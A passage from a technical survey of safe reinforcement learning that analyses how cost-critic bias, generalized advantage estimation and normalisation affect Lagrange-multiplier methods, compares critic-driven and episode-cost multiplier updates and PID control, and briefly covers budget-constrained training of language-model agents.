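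Some policy updates need a converted budget even when λ follows measured costs. In the ordinary Lagrangian, the budget drops out of the policy's objective. Li, Kim and Herbert use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty that makes the policy update depend on the budget too. They weight the cost gradient by λ + 0.1(Q_c − d_nominal), or by zero if this is negative.

On the Swimmer task, the budget is 10 per 1,000-step episode, the nominal budget is 1.0, and λ cannot exceed 0.5. A policy on budget with evenly spread costs has predictions close to 1, so its weight is close to λ. If the formula used the unconverted budget of 10, the weight would be zero until the prediction exceeded 5, even with λ at its cap. That prediction corresponds to about 50 costs per episode, five times the budget. Below that level, the measured signal would correctly indicate a violation whenever costs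 exceeded the budget, but the policy would not respond to it.

Li, Kim and Herbert call their conversion "a scale calibration rather than an unbiased estimate of the remaining budget". They add that ranking actions by discounted cost does not by itself guarantee that the policy meets an undiscounted episode budget. Their dual update multiplies the measured excess by the same conversion factor. This makes λ change about ten times more slowly for a given step size but does not alter the episode total at which λ settles.

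## Bias from generalized advantage estimation of costs

A Lagrange multiplier updated from measured episode costs is in the right units, but it affects the policy only through estimates of which actions lead to higher costs. PPO and similar on-policy algorithms usually compute these estimates with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which combines measured costs with the cost critic's predictions. If the critic underestimates the cost of the states an action leads to, GAE underestimates the cost of that action.

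### From critic error to advantage error

To estimate the cost advantage A_c(s, a), GAE starts from the temporal-difference error

δ_t = c_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t),

where V̂ is the critic's prediction. It then adds up the errors from the present step onwards, with shrinking weights:

Â_t = δ_t + γκδ_{t+1} + (γκ)²δ_{t+2} + …

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes the two extremes of the blending parameter κ, which most papers write as λ. At κ = 0, the estimate uses one measured cost and relies on the critic for all later costs. At κ = 1, the critic's predictions for later states cancel, which leaves the measured discounted costs minus V̂(s_t).

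Suppose the critic's prediction for each state is the true value plus an error e(s), which is negative for an underestimate. Each δ then contains an extra γe(s_{t+1}) − e(s_t). In the full sum, the error at a later state s_{t+l+1} appears twice, once with weight γ(γκ)^l and once with weight −(γκ)^{l+1}. Adding the two gives the bias of the estimate:

−e(s_t) + γ(1 − κ) Σ (γκ)^l E[e(s_{t+l+1})], summed over l = 0, 1, 2, …

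The error at the present state, −e(s_t), is the same for every action, so it does not change the expected policy gradient. Action probabilities must sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and multiplying them all by the same error still gives zero. Schulman and colleagues prove this for any quantity that does not depend on the chosen action. In PPO, the cancellation is exact only until clipping takes effect, because the clipping rule depends on the sign of the advantage.

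Errors at later states do not cancel, because the action influences which states come next. They make the estimated costs of some actions too low or too high, so the policy gradient points in the wrong direction.

### How κ trades bias for noise

Suppose one action leads to a region where the critic underestimates cost by 5 in every state, and another leads to states where the critic is accurate. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.95, the weights on the later errors add up to 0.0495/0.0595 = 0.83, so the first action's estimated cost advantage is 0.83 × 5 = 4.2 too low relative to the second's.

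If the first action's true cost is 3 higher, this bias reverses the order. The table shows how the comparison changes with κ. The last column assumes that the temporal-difference errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

| κ | Apparent extra cost of the first action (true value 3) | Variance of the estimate, relative to κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.95 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1.90 | 1.3 |
| 0.92 | −1.44 | 5.9 |
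| 0.95 | −1.16 | 8.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.51 | 25 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 50 |

The order is correct only when κ is above about 0.985. At κ = 1 the bias disappears, but the variance is almost six times as high as at 0.95, so the algorithm needs about six times as much data for the same precision.

GAE produces much less bias when the errors are brief. At κ = 0.95, the bias is 0.25 if the underestimated region lasts one step and 1.9 if it lasts ten.

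The weights (γκ)^l add up to 16.8, so measured costs matter mainly over roughly the first 17 steps. For a cost that arrives l steps after the action, the measurement supplies a share κ^l of the full discounted weight, and the critic has to supply the rest. From l = 14 on, the critic has to supply more than half.

This bias matters most when an action causes harm many steps later. Suppose an action makes a cost of 1 certain 50 steps later, and the critic fails to predict it. The discounted cost is 0.61, but the GAE estimate is only 0.047. With κ = 1, the estimate would average 0.61 whatever the critic predicted. A critic is especially likely to make this mistake when costs are rare.

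Schulman and colleagues usually got the best results with κ between 0.9 and 0.99, but they tuned it for rewards on tasks such as walking, where reward arrives at every step. Costs that are rare or late may need a higher κ. Algorithms often use one κ for both rewards and costs. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) list a single value of 0.95 for each of the ten earlier algorithms they test, taken from the defaults of the Safe Policy Optimization library. FSRL passes one value to its GAE calculation, while OmniSafe has a separate setting for costs.

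With an accurate critic, the GAE estimate is unbiased at any κ, so any bias comes from the critic's errors. Gao and colleagues found that on-policy critics underestimate cost, but using GAE in the policy update cannot by itself explain this.

The choice of κ can still affect how long a critic's error lasts. OmniSafe computes the cost advantage and the critic's training target in the same step, with the same κ. If the target is the old prediction plus the estimated advantage, as is usual, each round of exact training at κ = 0.95 shrinks a uniform error by 17%. The error then halves in about four rounds, compared with 69 at κ = 0.

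Schulman and colleagues also warn against retraining the critic before computing the advantages. If the critic fitted the latest batch perfectly, every temporal-difference error would be zero. If this happened with a cost critic, the penalty would have no effect on the policy, however large λ was.

### When the multiplier follows measured episode costs

OmniSafe's version of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier first updates λ from the average measured episode cost and then updates the policy. GAE bias therefore affects λ only indirectly, by producing a policy that incurs more or less cost than it would with accurate advantages.

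If the bias shrinks every cost advantage by the same factor, a larger Lagrange multiplier λ makes up for it. For example, a new critic might predict zero everywhere in an environment where each choice changes the cost of every later step by a constant amount. The correct total weight on those steps is 100, but GAE gives them 16.8, so the multiplier must be about six times as large to produce the same policy.

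With a step size of 0.01, λ rises from 1 to 6 only after the policy has exceeded the cost budget by a total of 500 units across updates. Once the critic has learned the true costs, a multiplier of 6 is far too high, and the policy is too cautious until λ comes down.

In most environments, the shrinkage is uneven. With the same untrained critic, an immediate cost keeps its full weight, but a cost 50 steps away keeps only 7.7% of its proper weight. λ would have to be 13 times as large to penalise the late cost correctly, and it would then penalise the immediate one 13 times too heavily.

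The bias can reverse the order of two actions, as it does at κ = 0.95 in the example with a true difference of 3. No value of λ can correct this ordering error.

GAE is one way an underestimating critic could have caused the violations that Gao and colleagues saw with the PID Lagrangian method. If the critic underestimates cost more in high-cost states than elsewhere, GAE biases the policy update towards actions that lead to those states. The bias depends on how the error differs between the states that competing actions lead to, which Gao and colleagues do not report.

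### What normalisation does to the multiplier

Many programs adjust the advantages before they use them, and some of these adjustments change what a given λ means.

Centring subtracts the batch average from every cost advantage. Because this shifts every action's advantage by the same amount, the expected policy gradient and the meaning of λ do not change.

Dividing advantages by their standard deviation changes the meaning of λ. If the program divides only the reward advantages, by their standard deviation σ_r, the policy maximises A_r/σ_r − λA_c. In the original units, each unit of cost then cancels λσ_r units of reward, or 0.2 units when λ = 1 and σ_r = 0.2. If σ_r later doubles while λ stays the same, the penalty in the original units also doubles.

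If the program also divides the cost advantages by their standard deviation σ_c, the exchange rate becomes λσ_r/σ_c. A uniform shrinkage from GAE then cancels out, because it shrinks σ_c by the same factor. But σ_c also falls when the policy becomes safer and costs become rare. A drop in σ_c from 1 to 0.1 multiplies both the penalty and any noise in the remaining estimates by ten.

OmniSafe's notes describe the same standardisation for reward and cost, but its code centres and rescales the reward advantages and only centres the cost advantages. The shrinkage from GAE therefore remains in the cost advantages, and the Lagrange multiplier λ has to compensate for it.

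OmniSafe's PPO then combines the reward and cost advantages as (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ). The division is meant to keep the update from growing with λ. It scales both terms equally, so one unit of cost advantage still offsets λ units of reward advantage. At λ = 9, reward has a weight of 0.1 and cost a weight of 0.9. Any other term in the loss, such as an entropy bonus, becomes ten times as strong relative to reward unless it is also divided by 1 + λ.

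Because of these choices, the same multiplier value may impose different penalties in different programs. A multiplier updated from measured costs adapts to the scaling, but a fixed value copied from another program may be far too strong or too weak.

### When the bias enters the constraint test

Some algorithms use the cost advantage to predict whether the next policy will be safe. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, accept a new policy π′ only if

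J_c(π) + E[A_c(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d.

Here J_c and d are both in discounted units. The average is over states that the current policy π visits and actions that π′ would take in them. The left side approximates the cost of π′ when the two policies are similar.

Suppose a robot chooses once, at the start, between two routes with discounted costs of 8 and 5. It takes the higher-cost route 30% of the time, so its expected cost is 5.9, within a budget of 6. A proposed update would raise that probability to 40%. The true expected cost would then be 6.2, so the test should reject the update. But if GAE makes the higher-cost route's cost appear 1.16 lower than the other's, as in the earlier example, the predicted expected cost is 5.78, so the update passes and appears to improve safety.

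The policy's measured cost will later exceed the budget, but detecting this may not help. When no update within the allowed step size satisfies the constraint, the algorithm takes a recovery step that only reduces estimated cost. With these advantage estimates, that step would make the robot take the costlier route even more often.

A uniform scale error can also make the cost oscillate around the budget. Achiam and colleagues solve for the multiplier from scratch at every update, so it cannot build up over time to offset the error. Suppose the estimated cost advantages are half their true size, the budget is 25 and the current cost is 23. The algorithm allows a predicted increase of 2, but the real increase is 4, so the new cost is 27. The next update targets a decrease of 2 but produces a decrease of 4, which returns the cost to 23. This swing continues indefinitely if reward always pushes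 the policy up to the predicted limit and the step size does not restrict the update. The swings die out if the estimates are shrunk less than this and grow if they are shrunk more.

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, derive a constraint test specifically for GAE. Their algorithm, CUP, first improves reward without regard to cost and then looks for the closest policy whose predicted cost is within budget. The prediction rests on this bound:

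J_c(π′) − J_c(π) ≤ E[Â_c + C·D]/(1 − γ̃), with γ̃ = γ(1 − κ)/(1 − γκ).

D measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and C is a penalty factor. *CSPO* (2026) describes γ̃ as an effective discount factor. γ̃ is also the fraction of a lasting critic error that GAE passes on, which is 0.83 at the usual settings.

The penalty factor is

C = 2γ̃(γκ(N − 1) + 1)ε/(1 − γ),

where N is the number of states and ε is the largest expected size of a temporal-difference error under the new policy. At κ = 0 the bound reduces to the one Achiam and colleagues proved. At κ = 0.95 it can be much looser. With 1,000 states and the same ε, the total penalty is about 47 times as large. In a task with continuous states, where N is infinite, the formula gives no finite limit on the cost.

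The bound also does not show how much harm a biased critic can do. Yang and colleagues prove their general theorem for any function in place of the critic, but for the cost bound they set that function to the current policy's true expected cost, so the bound has no separate term for the critic's error.

In CUP, a uniform critic error can make the test too strict. If the critic underestimates the cost value of every state by 5, each cost advantage is too high by 0.84, and dividing by 1 − γ̃ turns this into exactly 5. If J_c(π) comes from measured costs, the predicted cost of the next policy is then 5 too high. Centring the cost advantages removes this offset. The practical version of CUP updates the multiplier using the current policy's estimated cost minus the budget, without the advantage term, so neither the offset nor the centring affects the multiplier.

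On five simulated robot tasks, Yang and colleagues report average costs just below the limit, such as 23.3 against a limit of 24.5 for a swimming robot. Wagner and colleagues tested CUP with a limit of zero and found average costs of about 110 per episode on two goal-reaching tasks. The second result shows that the bound does not guarantee safety in practice. We cannot conclude from it that GAE is the cause, because the safer algorithms in the same comparison also used κ = 0.95.

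### Experiments that vary κ for costs

Achiam and colleagues varied κ separately for costs. With γ = 0.995, they kept κ at 0.95 for reward and tried 0.5, 0.92 and 1 for cost. A cost value below 1 was necessary for a four-legged robot and a humanoid. They chose 0.5, though 0.92 worked nearly as well. For a simple point robot, the choice made no difference. They describe these results only in words, without giving costs or learning curves for the different settings.

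The similar results at κ = 0.5 and κ = 0.92 fit the bias formula. At γ = 0.995, a lasting error of 5 produces a bias of 4.95 at κ = 0.5 and 4.70 at κ = 0.92, so at both settings the estimates of lasting cost differences come almost entirely from the critic.

More surprisingly, setting κ = 1, which removes the bias, led to unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues attribute this to substantial overestimates of the size of the cost gradient. Noise probably contributed, because random errors make an estimated gradient longer on average. If the true gradient has length 1 and the noise typically has length 2 in unrelated directions, the estimate has a length of about 2.2, but moving along it changes the true cost at a rate of only 0.45. The actual cost reduction is therefore about a fifth of the predicted one. The point robot's episodes lasted at most 65 steps, against 500 or 1,000 for the other robots,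 so less noise could accumulate.

Wagner and colleagues compared κ = 1 with κ = 0.95, but apparently changed κ for reward and cost together. Their algorithm aims for zero cost and has no Lagrange multiplier. Each update must achieve at least a fraction β of the largest cost reduction possible within the allowed step. The table gives the share of episodes with no unsafe steps.

| Task | κ = 1, β = 0.75 | κ = 0.95, β = 0.75 | κ = 0.95, β = 0.8 |
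|---|---|---|---|
| Car, reaching goals | 66% | 40% | 62% |
| Point robot, reaching goals | 68% | 51% | 69% |
| Car, driving in circles | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Swimming robot | 98% | 100% | 98% |

With β = 0.75, the lower κ made the policy less safe and increased its reward on three of the four tasks. Raising β to 0.8 removed most of the difference. Uniformly smaller cost advantages cannot explain the loss of safety, because β is a fraction of the estimated reduction, so the scale cancels out. Uneven errors in the cost critic could explain it, but so could better reward estimates that made the policy pursue its goals more effectively. The released code includes a version with a critic for reward only, which could help separate these explanations, but the comparison lists only one version with GAE.

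Neither experiment measured the error in the cost advantages, so the size of this bias in practice is unknown. A direct test would restart a simulator many times from the same state, try two different actions, and compare the measured difference in cost with the GAE estimates at several values of κ. The reward estimates and λ would have to stay fixed.

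## Critic estimates or measured episode costs as the signal for the multiplier

Updating λ from measured episode costs keeps errors in the level of the critic's estimates out of the multiplier, but the measurements are noisy and delayed. A critic provides a steadier estimate at every training update, but its bias carries over into λ.

### The two updates

A critic-driven dual update draws N states from the replay buffer, lets the current policy choose an action in each, and averages the predicted costs:

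λ ← max(0, λ + η[(1/N) Σ Q_c(s_i, a_i) − d_nominal]).

An episode-cost dual update averages the undiscounted totals C_1, …, C_M of the latest M training episodes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η[(1/M) Σ C_j − d]).

The table below sorts well-known methods by the signal they use. Hogewind and colleagues describe WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic), the critic-driven algorithm from 2021, and Safe SLAC is their own algorithm. CAL is the algorithm of Wu and colleagues. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) released the SafeRL-Kit toolkit in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*. The toolkit's off-policy Lagrangian method also updates λ from the critic.

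| Method | Training data | Signal for λ |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, OmniSafe version | On-policy | Measured episode costs |
| PID Lagrangian | On-policy | Measured episode costs |
| Safe SLAC | Off-policy | Measured episode costs |
| Soft actor-critic with a multiplier, OmniSafe version | Off-policy | Measured episode costs |
| WCSAC | Off-policy | Cost critic |
| CAL | Off-policy | Cost critics |
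| COX-Q | Off-policy | Cost critics |
| SafeRL-Kit, Lagrangian method | Off-policy | Cost critic |

On-policy methods collect new episodes before every policy update, so measured episode costs are the obvious choice for updating the multiplier. The choice between measured costs and critic estimates is less clear for off-policy methods.

### What each signal offers

When a policy changes quickly, a critic can estimate the cost after each change, while the average cost measured over recent episodes reflects a mixture of earlier policies. Collecting ten new episodes of 1,000 steps takes 10,000 environment steps. In that time, an off-policy agent with one training update per step changes its policy 10,000 times, and one with 20 updates per step, as in most of Wu and colleagues' experiments, changes it 200,000 times.

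A critic can also estimate a policy's cost before the policy runs. Wu and colleagues tested CAL on a real-world auto-bidding task in which the policy that collects data must stay fixed during each long collection period. Training continues on the stored data, but the updated policy runs no episodes until the next period, so a multiplier update based on episode costs would have no new measurements to use until then.

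Averaging over many states also makes the critic's estimate less noisy. If predictions vary between states with a standard deviation of 3, the average over 256 states has a standard error of 0.19, or 7.5% of a nominal budget of 2.5. But frequent updates do not supply independent information, because the critic barely changes from one update to the next and its error stays nearly the same. With η = 0.001, a critic that is 0.5 too low subtracts 0.5 from λ over 1,000 updates.

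Measured episode totals come directly from the robot's behaviour, so they can be used to update λ without conversion or a neural network's estimate. Their average is unbiased when the policy is fixed and the episodes are complete.

### Safe SLAC and the failure of a critic-driven update

Hogewind and colleagues designed Safe SLAC for robots that observe their surroundings only through a camera. The algorithm learns a model that infers the hidden state of the environment from a sequence of 64 × 64 pixel images, then trains a reward critic, a cost critic and a policy on the inferred state.

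Hogewind and colleagues found that the agent failed to learn safe policies when the critic's estimates drove the updates to λ, and that TD3's techniques did not remove the critic's bias. TD3 trains two critics to limit selection bias, updates the policy less often than the critics, and adds noise to the actions in the training targets. They attribute the remaining bias to the robot's limited view, off-policy learning, and training targets that rely almost entirely on the critic's own predictions. They therefore updated λ using the undiscounted cost of each training episode instead, which they found stable and effective as long as λ changed slowly.

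They tested the final algorithm on six Safety Gym tasks with the usual budget of 25 and three random seeds per task. In four of the tasks, a point robot had to reach goals (at two difficulty levels), press buttons or push a box. In the other two, a car and the four-legged Doggo had to reach goals. At regular intervals during training, they ran the policy for ten test episodes, which did not affect λ.

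Safe SLAC learned a safe policy on nearly all the tasks. On DoggoGoal1, it earned much more reward than the other algorithms, but its average cost was slightly over the limit. Raising the learning rate of λ from 0.000002 to 0.000006 made the policy significantly safer and lowered its reward. The violation was therefore at least partly due to the multiplier rising too slowly, which can happen even when the cost signal is correct. The paper's text gives the default learning rate as 0.000002, but its appendix lists 0.0002, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to check the code. On the box-pushing task, the policy was safe but made little progress because the box blocked the camera.

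The paper reports the critic-driven failure in a few sentences, without learning curves or an ablation (an experiment that changes only one component). Function-approximation error may not have been the only cause. If the failed version compared the critic's average directly with the budget of 25, even an accurate critic would have let costs settle at about 62.5 per episode, given 500 decisions per episode and a cost discount of 0.995. Converting the budget to the critic's discounted scale would have corrected most of this error. The replay buffer also held 200,000 decisions, or 400 full episodes, so states from earlier policies could have distorted the average. Switching to measured costs removed all of these possible causes at once.

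In SafeRL-Kit, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues aimed for policies with no unsafe steps and set the threshold for predicted discounted cost at 0.1. With γ = 0.99 and an accurate critic, that threshold would limit a steady policy to about 0.1% unsafe steps. After training with five random seeds, the critic-driven Lagrangian method averaged 0.03% unsafe steps on a pole-balancing task, 2.5% on a Safety Gym goal task and 27% on a speed-limited walking robot. Underestimated costs could explain the two large overruns, but the experiment did not measure the critic's bias. The paper also reports that λ oscillated and that the results depended heavily on λ's learning rate.

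Other off-policy results suggest that using measured costs may not be enough. Li and colleagues cite the OmniSafe benchmark as evidence that off-policy methods struggle to stay within budget, which they attribute to underestimated costs. Yet OmniSafe's soft actor-critic code updates λ from measured episode costs. If the benchmark used the same update, underestimation could not have lowered λ directly, and the violations must have come from the policy update, exploration, or a multiplier that adapted badly.

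### Errors in measured episode costs

If the total cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 40, the average of ten episodes has a standard error of 40/√10, or about 12.6, which is about half of a budget of 25. With η = 0.01, this noise moves λ by about 0.13 at each update.

In the example where the best reward is 10√J, the correct multiplier is 1. If the policy adapts fully between updates, the noise makes λ fluctuate around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.15, and the policy's true cost fluctuates by about 7. Reducing η to 0.002 cuts the cost fluctuation to about 3, but λ then needs about seven updates, or 70 episodes, to halve an error instead of one update.

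Rare, very high-cost episodes are harder to handle. If one episode in 20 costs 600 and the rest cost nothing, the true mean is 30, which is over budget. But 60% of ten-episode windows contain no cost. With η = 0.01, each of these windows lowers λ by 0.25, unless λ is already close to zero. A window with one high-cost episode raises it by 0.35. The average change is +0.05, which is in the right direction, but λ falls most of the time. Estimating the mean cost with a standard error of 5 would require nearly 700 episodes.

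The critic has an advantage here because it can reuse old episodes. A replay buffer with a million transitions holds 1,000 of these episodes, about 50 of them costly, and the critic can train on each many times. A ten-episode average drops a costly episode once it leaves the window. The old episodes help only if the current policy still gets into similar situations and the critic has learned to predict their costs.

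Episode costs in standard benchmarks are also skewed, though less severely. On a task where a car reaches goals, *Saute RL* (2022) reports a mean cost of 16.65 for TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, but a tenth of episodes cost 51 or more, so the standard deviation per episode is at least 11. An acceptable average can therefore hide many costly episodes, and neither signal would detect them because both estimate an average.

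Episode costs measured during training may differ from those of the policy that people eventually use. An agent that explores by adding random noise to its actions may hit more hazards because of the noise. If the noise adds 8 to the cost of each episode, an update based on episode costs holds the noisy policy's cost at the limit of 25, and the final policy, which runs without noise, has a cost of only 17. In principle, a critic that evaluates actions without the noise avoids this bias. The final policy can also have a higher cost than the training policy, for example if the noise kept the agent from reaching a high-reward area full of hazards.

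Incomplete episodes cause another error. Suppose eight parallel simulators each run for 500 steps per batch, but a full episode lasts 1,000 steps. If the program treats each piece as a full episode and costs are evenly spread, it records half the true cost, and λ settles when the true cost is 50, twice the limit. Waiting for episodes to finish fixes this but adds delay. If episode lengths vary, the earliest average also contains too many short episodes, because they finish first.

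### Delay, oscillation and PID control

The ordinary dual update tends to overshoot even with exact costs. λ rises while the cost is over budget, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the budget. The penalty is then too high and pushes the cost below the budget, after which λ falls and the cycle can repeat. Stooke and colleagues identify this quarter-cycle lag between cost and multiplier as typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

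Late measurements make oscillation worse. In the 10√J example with an accurate signal and no delay, λ is stable for step sizes up to 0.04. If each cost estimate arrives one update late, the limit falls to 0.02. With a delay of five updates, it falls to 0.0057, so the step size of 0.01 used in most of these examples would produce growing oscillations.

The PID rule of Stooke and colleagues, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms, computes at each update

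Δ = Ĵ_c − d,

I ← max(0, I + Δ),

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D max(0, Ĵ_c − previous Ĵ_c)).

The integral I is the running sum of past errors. The proportional term raises λ as soon as cost exceeds the budget and lowers it as soon as cost drops below the budget. The derivative term raises λ when cost is rising, even within the budget, but does not lower it when cost is falling. K_P, K_I and K_D are fixed weights, and setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary update.

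A rough calculation shows how much the proportional term reduces oscillation. Suppose the policy closes a tenth of the gap to its best response in each update, cost falls by 50 per unit of λ near the equilibrium, and K_I = 0.01. In a continuous-time approximation without the proportional term, a cost that starts 20 over budget falls to about 10 below it, then rises to about 5 above. With K_P = 0.05, the cost first falls to only about 0.4 below budget.

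The proportional term passes measurement noise straight to λ. At K_P = 0.05, noise with a standard error of 12.6 shifts λ by about 0.63 at each update, five times as much as it does through the integral term. The derivative term counts only increases in cost, so noise raises λ on average. If successive cost estimates are independent, the measured increase averages 7.1 even when the true cost is constant. The integral term compensates for this while it is above zero. If the policy would be safe without any penalty, the integral term stays near zero and the derivative term adds an unnecessary penalty. Stooke and colleagues smooth the inputs to the proportional and derivative terms to limit the effect of noise.

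In their PPO experiments on a task where the four-legged Doggo presses buttons, costs oscillated under the ordinary update at budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 damped the oscillations. Raising K_I also reduced them, but at K_I = 0.1 the penalty jumped between its extremes and the agent earned less reward over the long run. With K_I = 0.001 and proportional control, the penalty stayed fairly steady. Across four tasks, with four runs per setting, the proportional term reduced total violation during training whenever K_I was below 0.1. A derivative term also removed the initial overshoot in one of their tests.

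The benefit may not carry over to every set of tasks. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between PID control and the ordinary multiplier update, even after considerable tuning. On the car task, PID control had a lower mean cost than the ordinary update (13.72 against 16.65), but the worst 1% of its episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with at least 64 for the ordinary update.

Critic-driven methods can also use a fast correction. CAL and COX-Q apply an extra penalty when estimated cost exceeds the budget, which works much like a proportional term, so oscillation alone is not a reason to prefer the critic as a signal. If the critic is biased, however, the fast correction pulls the policy towards the same wrong cost as λ does.

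Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* that a multiplier reacts only after a violation. They replace it with a barrier, a penalty that grows as the policy approaches the limit. Its weight on cost is 1/(τ × remaining budget), up to a maximum of τ. With τ = 2, the weight is 0.1 when 5 units of budget remain, 0.5 when one unit remains, and 2 when a quarter of a unit or less remains. The barrier avoids the wait for λ to build up, but the policy must leave some of the budget unused to generate the penalty. The method must also estimate the remaining budget, so biased cost estimates still move the effective limit.

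Their objection overstates the weakness of the ordinary update. They describe the Lagrangian penalty as zero whenever the constraint holds, but λ keeps the value it has accumulated from past violations and usually remains positive when the cost is at the budget.

### How automatic multipliers perform in practice

In a study revised in March 2026, Spoor and colleagues compared the ordinary multiplier update with a proportional-integral version on eight tasks. They used OmniSafe's PPO implementations, tested two budgets per task with ten seeds per setting, and trained each policy for 35 million steps.

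The ordinary update came close to the budget on average. In 16 combinations of task and budget, its mean final cost exceeded the budget four times, and the largest relative overrun was a cost of 27.75 against a budget of 25. It was sometimes too cautious when the budget was loose, with a mean cost of 315 against a budget of 400 on one task. The proportional-integral version exceeded the budget in seven combinations. Its worst result was a cost of 27.47 against a budget of 10, on a task where a point robot reaches goals.

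That overrun probably came from a multiplier that rose too slowly. The best fixed multiplier for this task and budget was 4.67, while the learned one started at 1 with K_I = 0.0001. An excess of 17.5 would then raise the integral term by less than 0.002 per update, or about 3 over the roughly 1,750 updates in a training run. Spoor and colleagues tested only one set of PID weights, so their results do not show that PID control is worse in general. They conclude that neither rule is consistently best and that the budget affects which one performs better.

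Some runs were also unsafe even though the average cost was within the budget. On a button-pressing task with a budget of 25, the proportional-integral version had a mean cost of 24.85, with a standard deviation of 8.39 across seeds. If the results were roughly normally distributed, almost half the runs would be over budget. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter budget than they need.

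Their preliminary experiment with SAC used only fixed multipliers, so it does not compare the two signals for off-policy learning. None of the studies above reports a comparison in which only the signal for λ changes.

### What a measured signal cannot repair

An episode-cost update can offset a uniform scale error in the critic, but not an error in how the critic ranks actions by cost. The earlier two-zone arena shows how much damage a ranking error can do under each signal. The best reward in each zone is again 7.07 times the square root of the cost there, now up to a cost of 30, and the ideal policy still earns 50 on a budget of 25. The critic is accurate in the first zone but reverses the ranking in the second, where it predicts 30 minus the true cost. Any penalty then pushes the policy towards the most costly behaviour in the second zone, for which the critic predicts zero cost.

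With a critic-driven update, λ settles when the predicted cost is 25, all of it in the first zone. The true cost is 55, more than twice the budget, and the reward is 74. With measured costs, λ keeps rising because the second zone alone costs 30. The policy gives up nearly all the reward in the first zone, and its total reward falls towards 39 while its cost stays above 30. Using measured costs reduces the budget violation, but the policy still earns less reward and is less safe than the ideal policy.

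Measured episode costs do make this failure visible. If λ keeps rising while measured costs stay over budget, that is a warning that the policy update is not working or that the budget is impossible to meet. When the critic's estimates drive the update, λ and the predicted cost both look normal.

The table compares the two signals under a budget of 25. Every row uses the 10√J example except the one with reversed order. The critic's estimates are in episode units, so the budget needs no conversion.

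| Source of error | True cost with critic-driven λ | True cost with episode-cost λ |
|---|---|---|
| Critic underestimates every cost by 10 | 35, over budget | 25 |
| Critic overestimates every cost by 10 | 15, too cautious | 25 |
| Critic halves every cost | 50, over budget | 25 |
| Critic reverses the order in one zone | 55, over budget | Falls towards 30, with λ rising |
| Exploration noise adds 8 to training costs | 25, if the critic ignores the noise | 17 without the noise, too cautious |
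| Program counts half-episodes as complete | 25 | 50, over budget |

### Combining the two signals

*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), a survey, describes an algorithm that updates the policy on-policy but updates λ using old data. To make λ learn faster, it uses that data to estimate the current policy's cost from the start of an episode, then updates λ from the estimate. Because the estimate is for the start state, it avoids averaging over states that the current policy no longer visits, but its accuracy still depends on how well the method can evaluate a new policy from old data.

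COX-Q, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, also uses both signals, but it uses measured costs only to restrain exploration, not to correct λ. A more direct combination would use measured costs to correct the critic's average. The program would subtract the critic's estimate from the measured cost in the same units, smooth this difference over time, and add it to the critic's estimate before each dual update. The corrected estimate would keep the critic's fast changes but remove its lasting bias.

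If the critic underestimates by 10 and the correction moves a tenth of the way towards the latest measured gap after every ten episodes, half of the bias disappears after about 70 episodes. If the ten-episode averages have a standard error of 12.6, the standard error of the smoothed correction is 2.9. This scheme would react slowly to a sudden change in the bias, and it would not correct ordering errors in the policy update. None of the studies discussed here tests it.

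### Multipliers for language-model agents

Recent work on language models uses measured costs instead of a cost critic. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters as agents to finish tasks within a stated budget of tokens, tool calls or steps. Most of the tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps.

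Two of the training objectives that Lamb and colleagues compared, Rate and Dual, learn a separate multiplier for each budget, so the agent cannot offset violations of tight budgets by complying with generous ones. The constraint applies to the probability of overspending, so the signal is the share of runs in the latest batch that exceeded the budget. The multiplier rises when this share is above a permitted rate and falls when it is below. Lamb and colleagues do not smooth the signal across batches, so that it reflects the current policy.

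The program can count tokens and tool calls exactly, and the training algorithm compares several runs of the same task with each other, so it needs no value network. The measured overrun rate still has sampling error. If a batch contains 32 independent runs at one budget and the true overrun rate is 10%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. Runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes, which makes the error larger. The rate counts every overrun equally, so a single very large one cannot dominate the signal.

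The measured signal does not guarantee compliance here either. Lamb and colleagues cap the penalty so that a successful run that overspends never scores below a failed run that stays within budget, and overspending can persist once the penalty reaches the cap. The penalty can also drop out of the policy update, which scores each run relative to its group's average. If every run in a group overspends, they all receive the same penalty and it cancels out, however large the multiplier is. Dual adds a second penalty that grows with the size of the overrun, up to a limit, so it can still distinguish between runs in such a group.

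Across eight experiments, Dual had the smallest average gap to the best method's rate of success within budget, at 2.9 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for Rate. But a simple rule that gave no reward to any run over budget had an average gap of 3.3 points without learning a multiplier. A fixed negative reward for every run over budget generally produced the best compliance. Most of these comparisons used one training seed, so the difference between Dual and the simple rule may not be reliable. Lamb and colleagues advise anyone with a strict budget to enforce it with a cutoff.

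## Deliberate overestimation and excess conservatism

If a cost critic tends to underestimate, one remedy is to train with deliberately raised estimates, intended to lie above the true cost. The remaining errors should then leave some of the budget unused instead of causing violations. Raising the estimates too much leads to excess conservatism.

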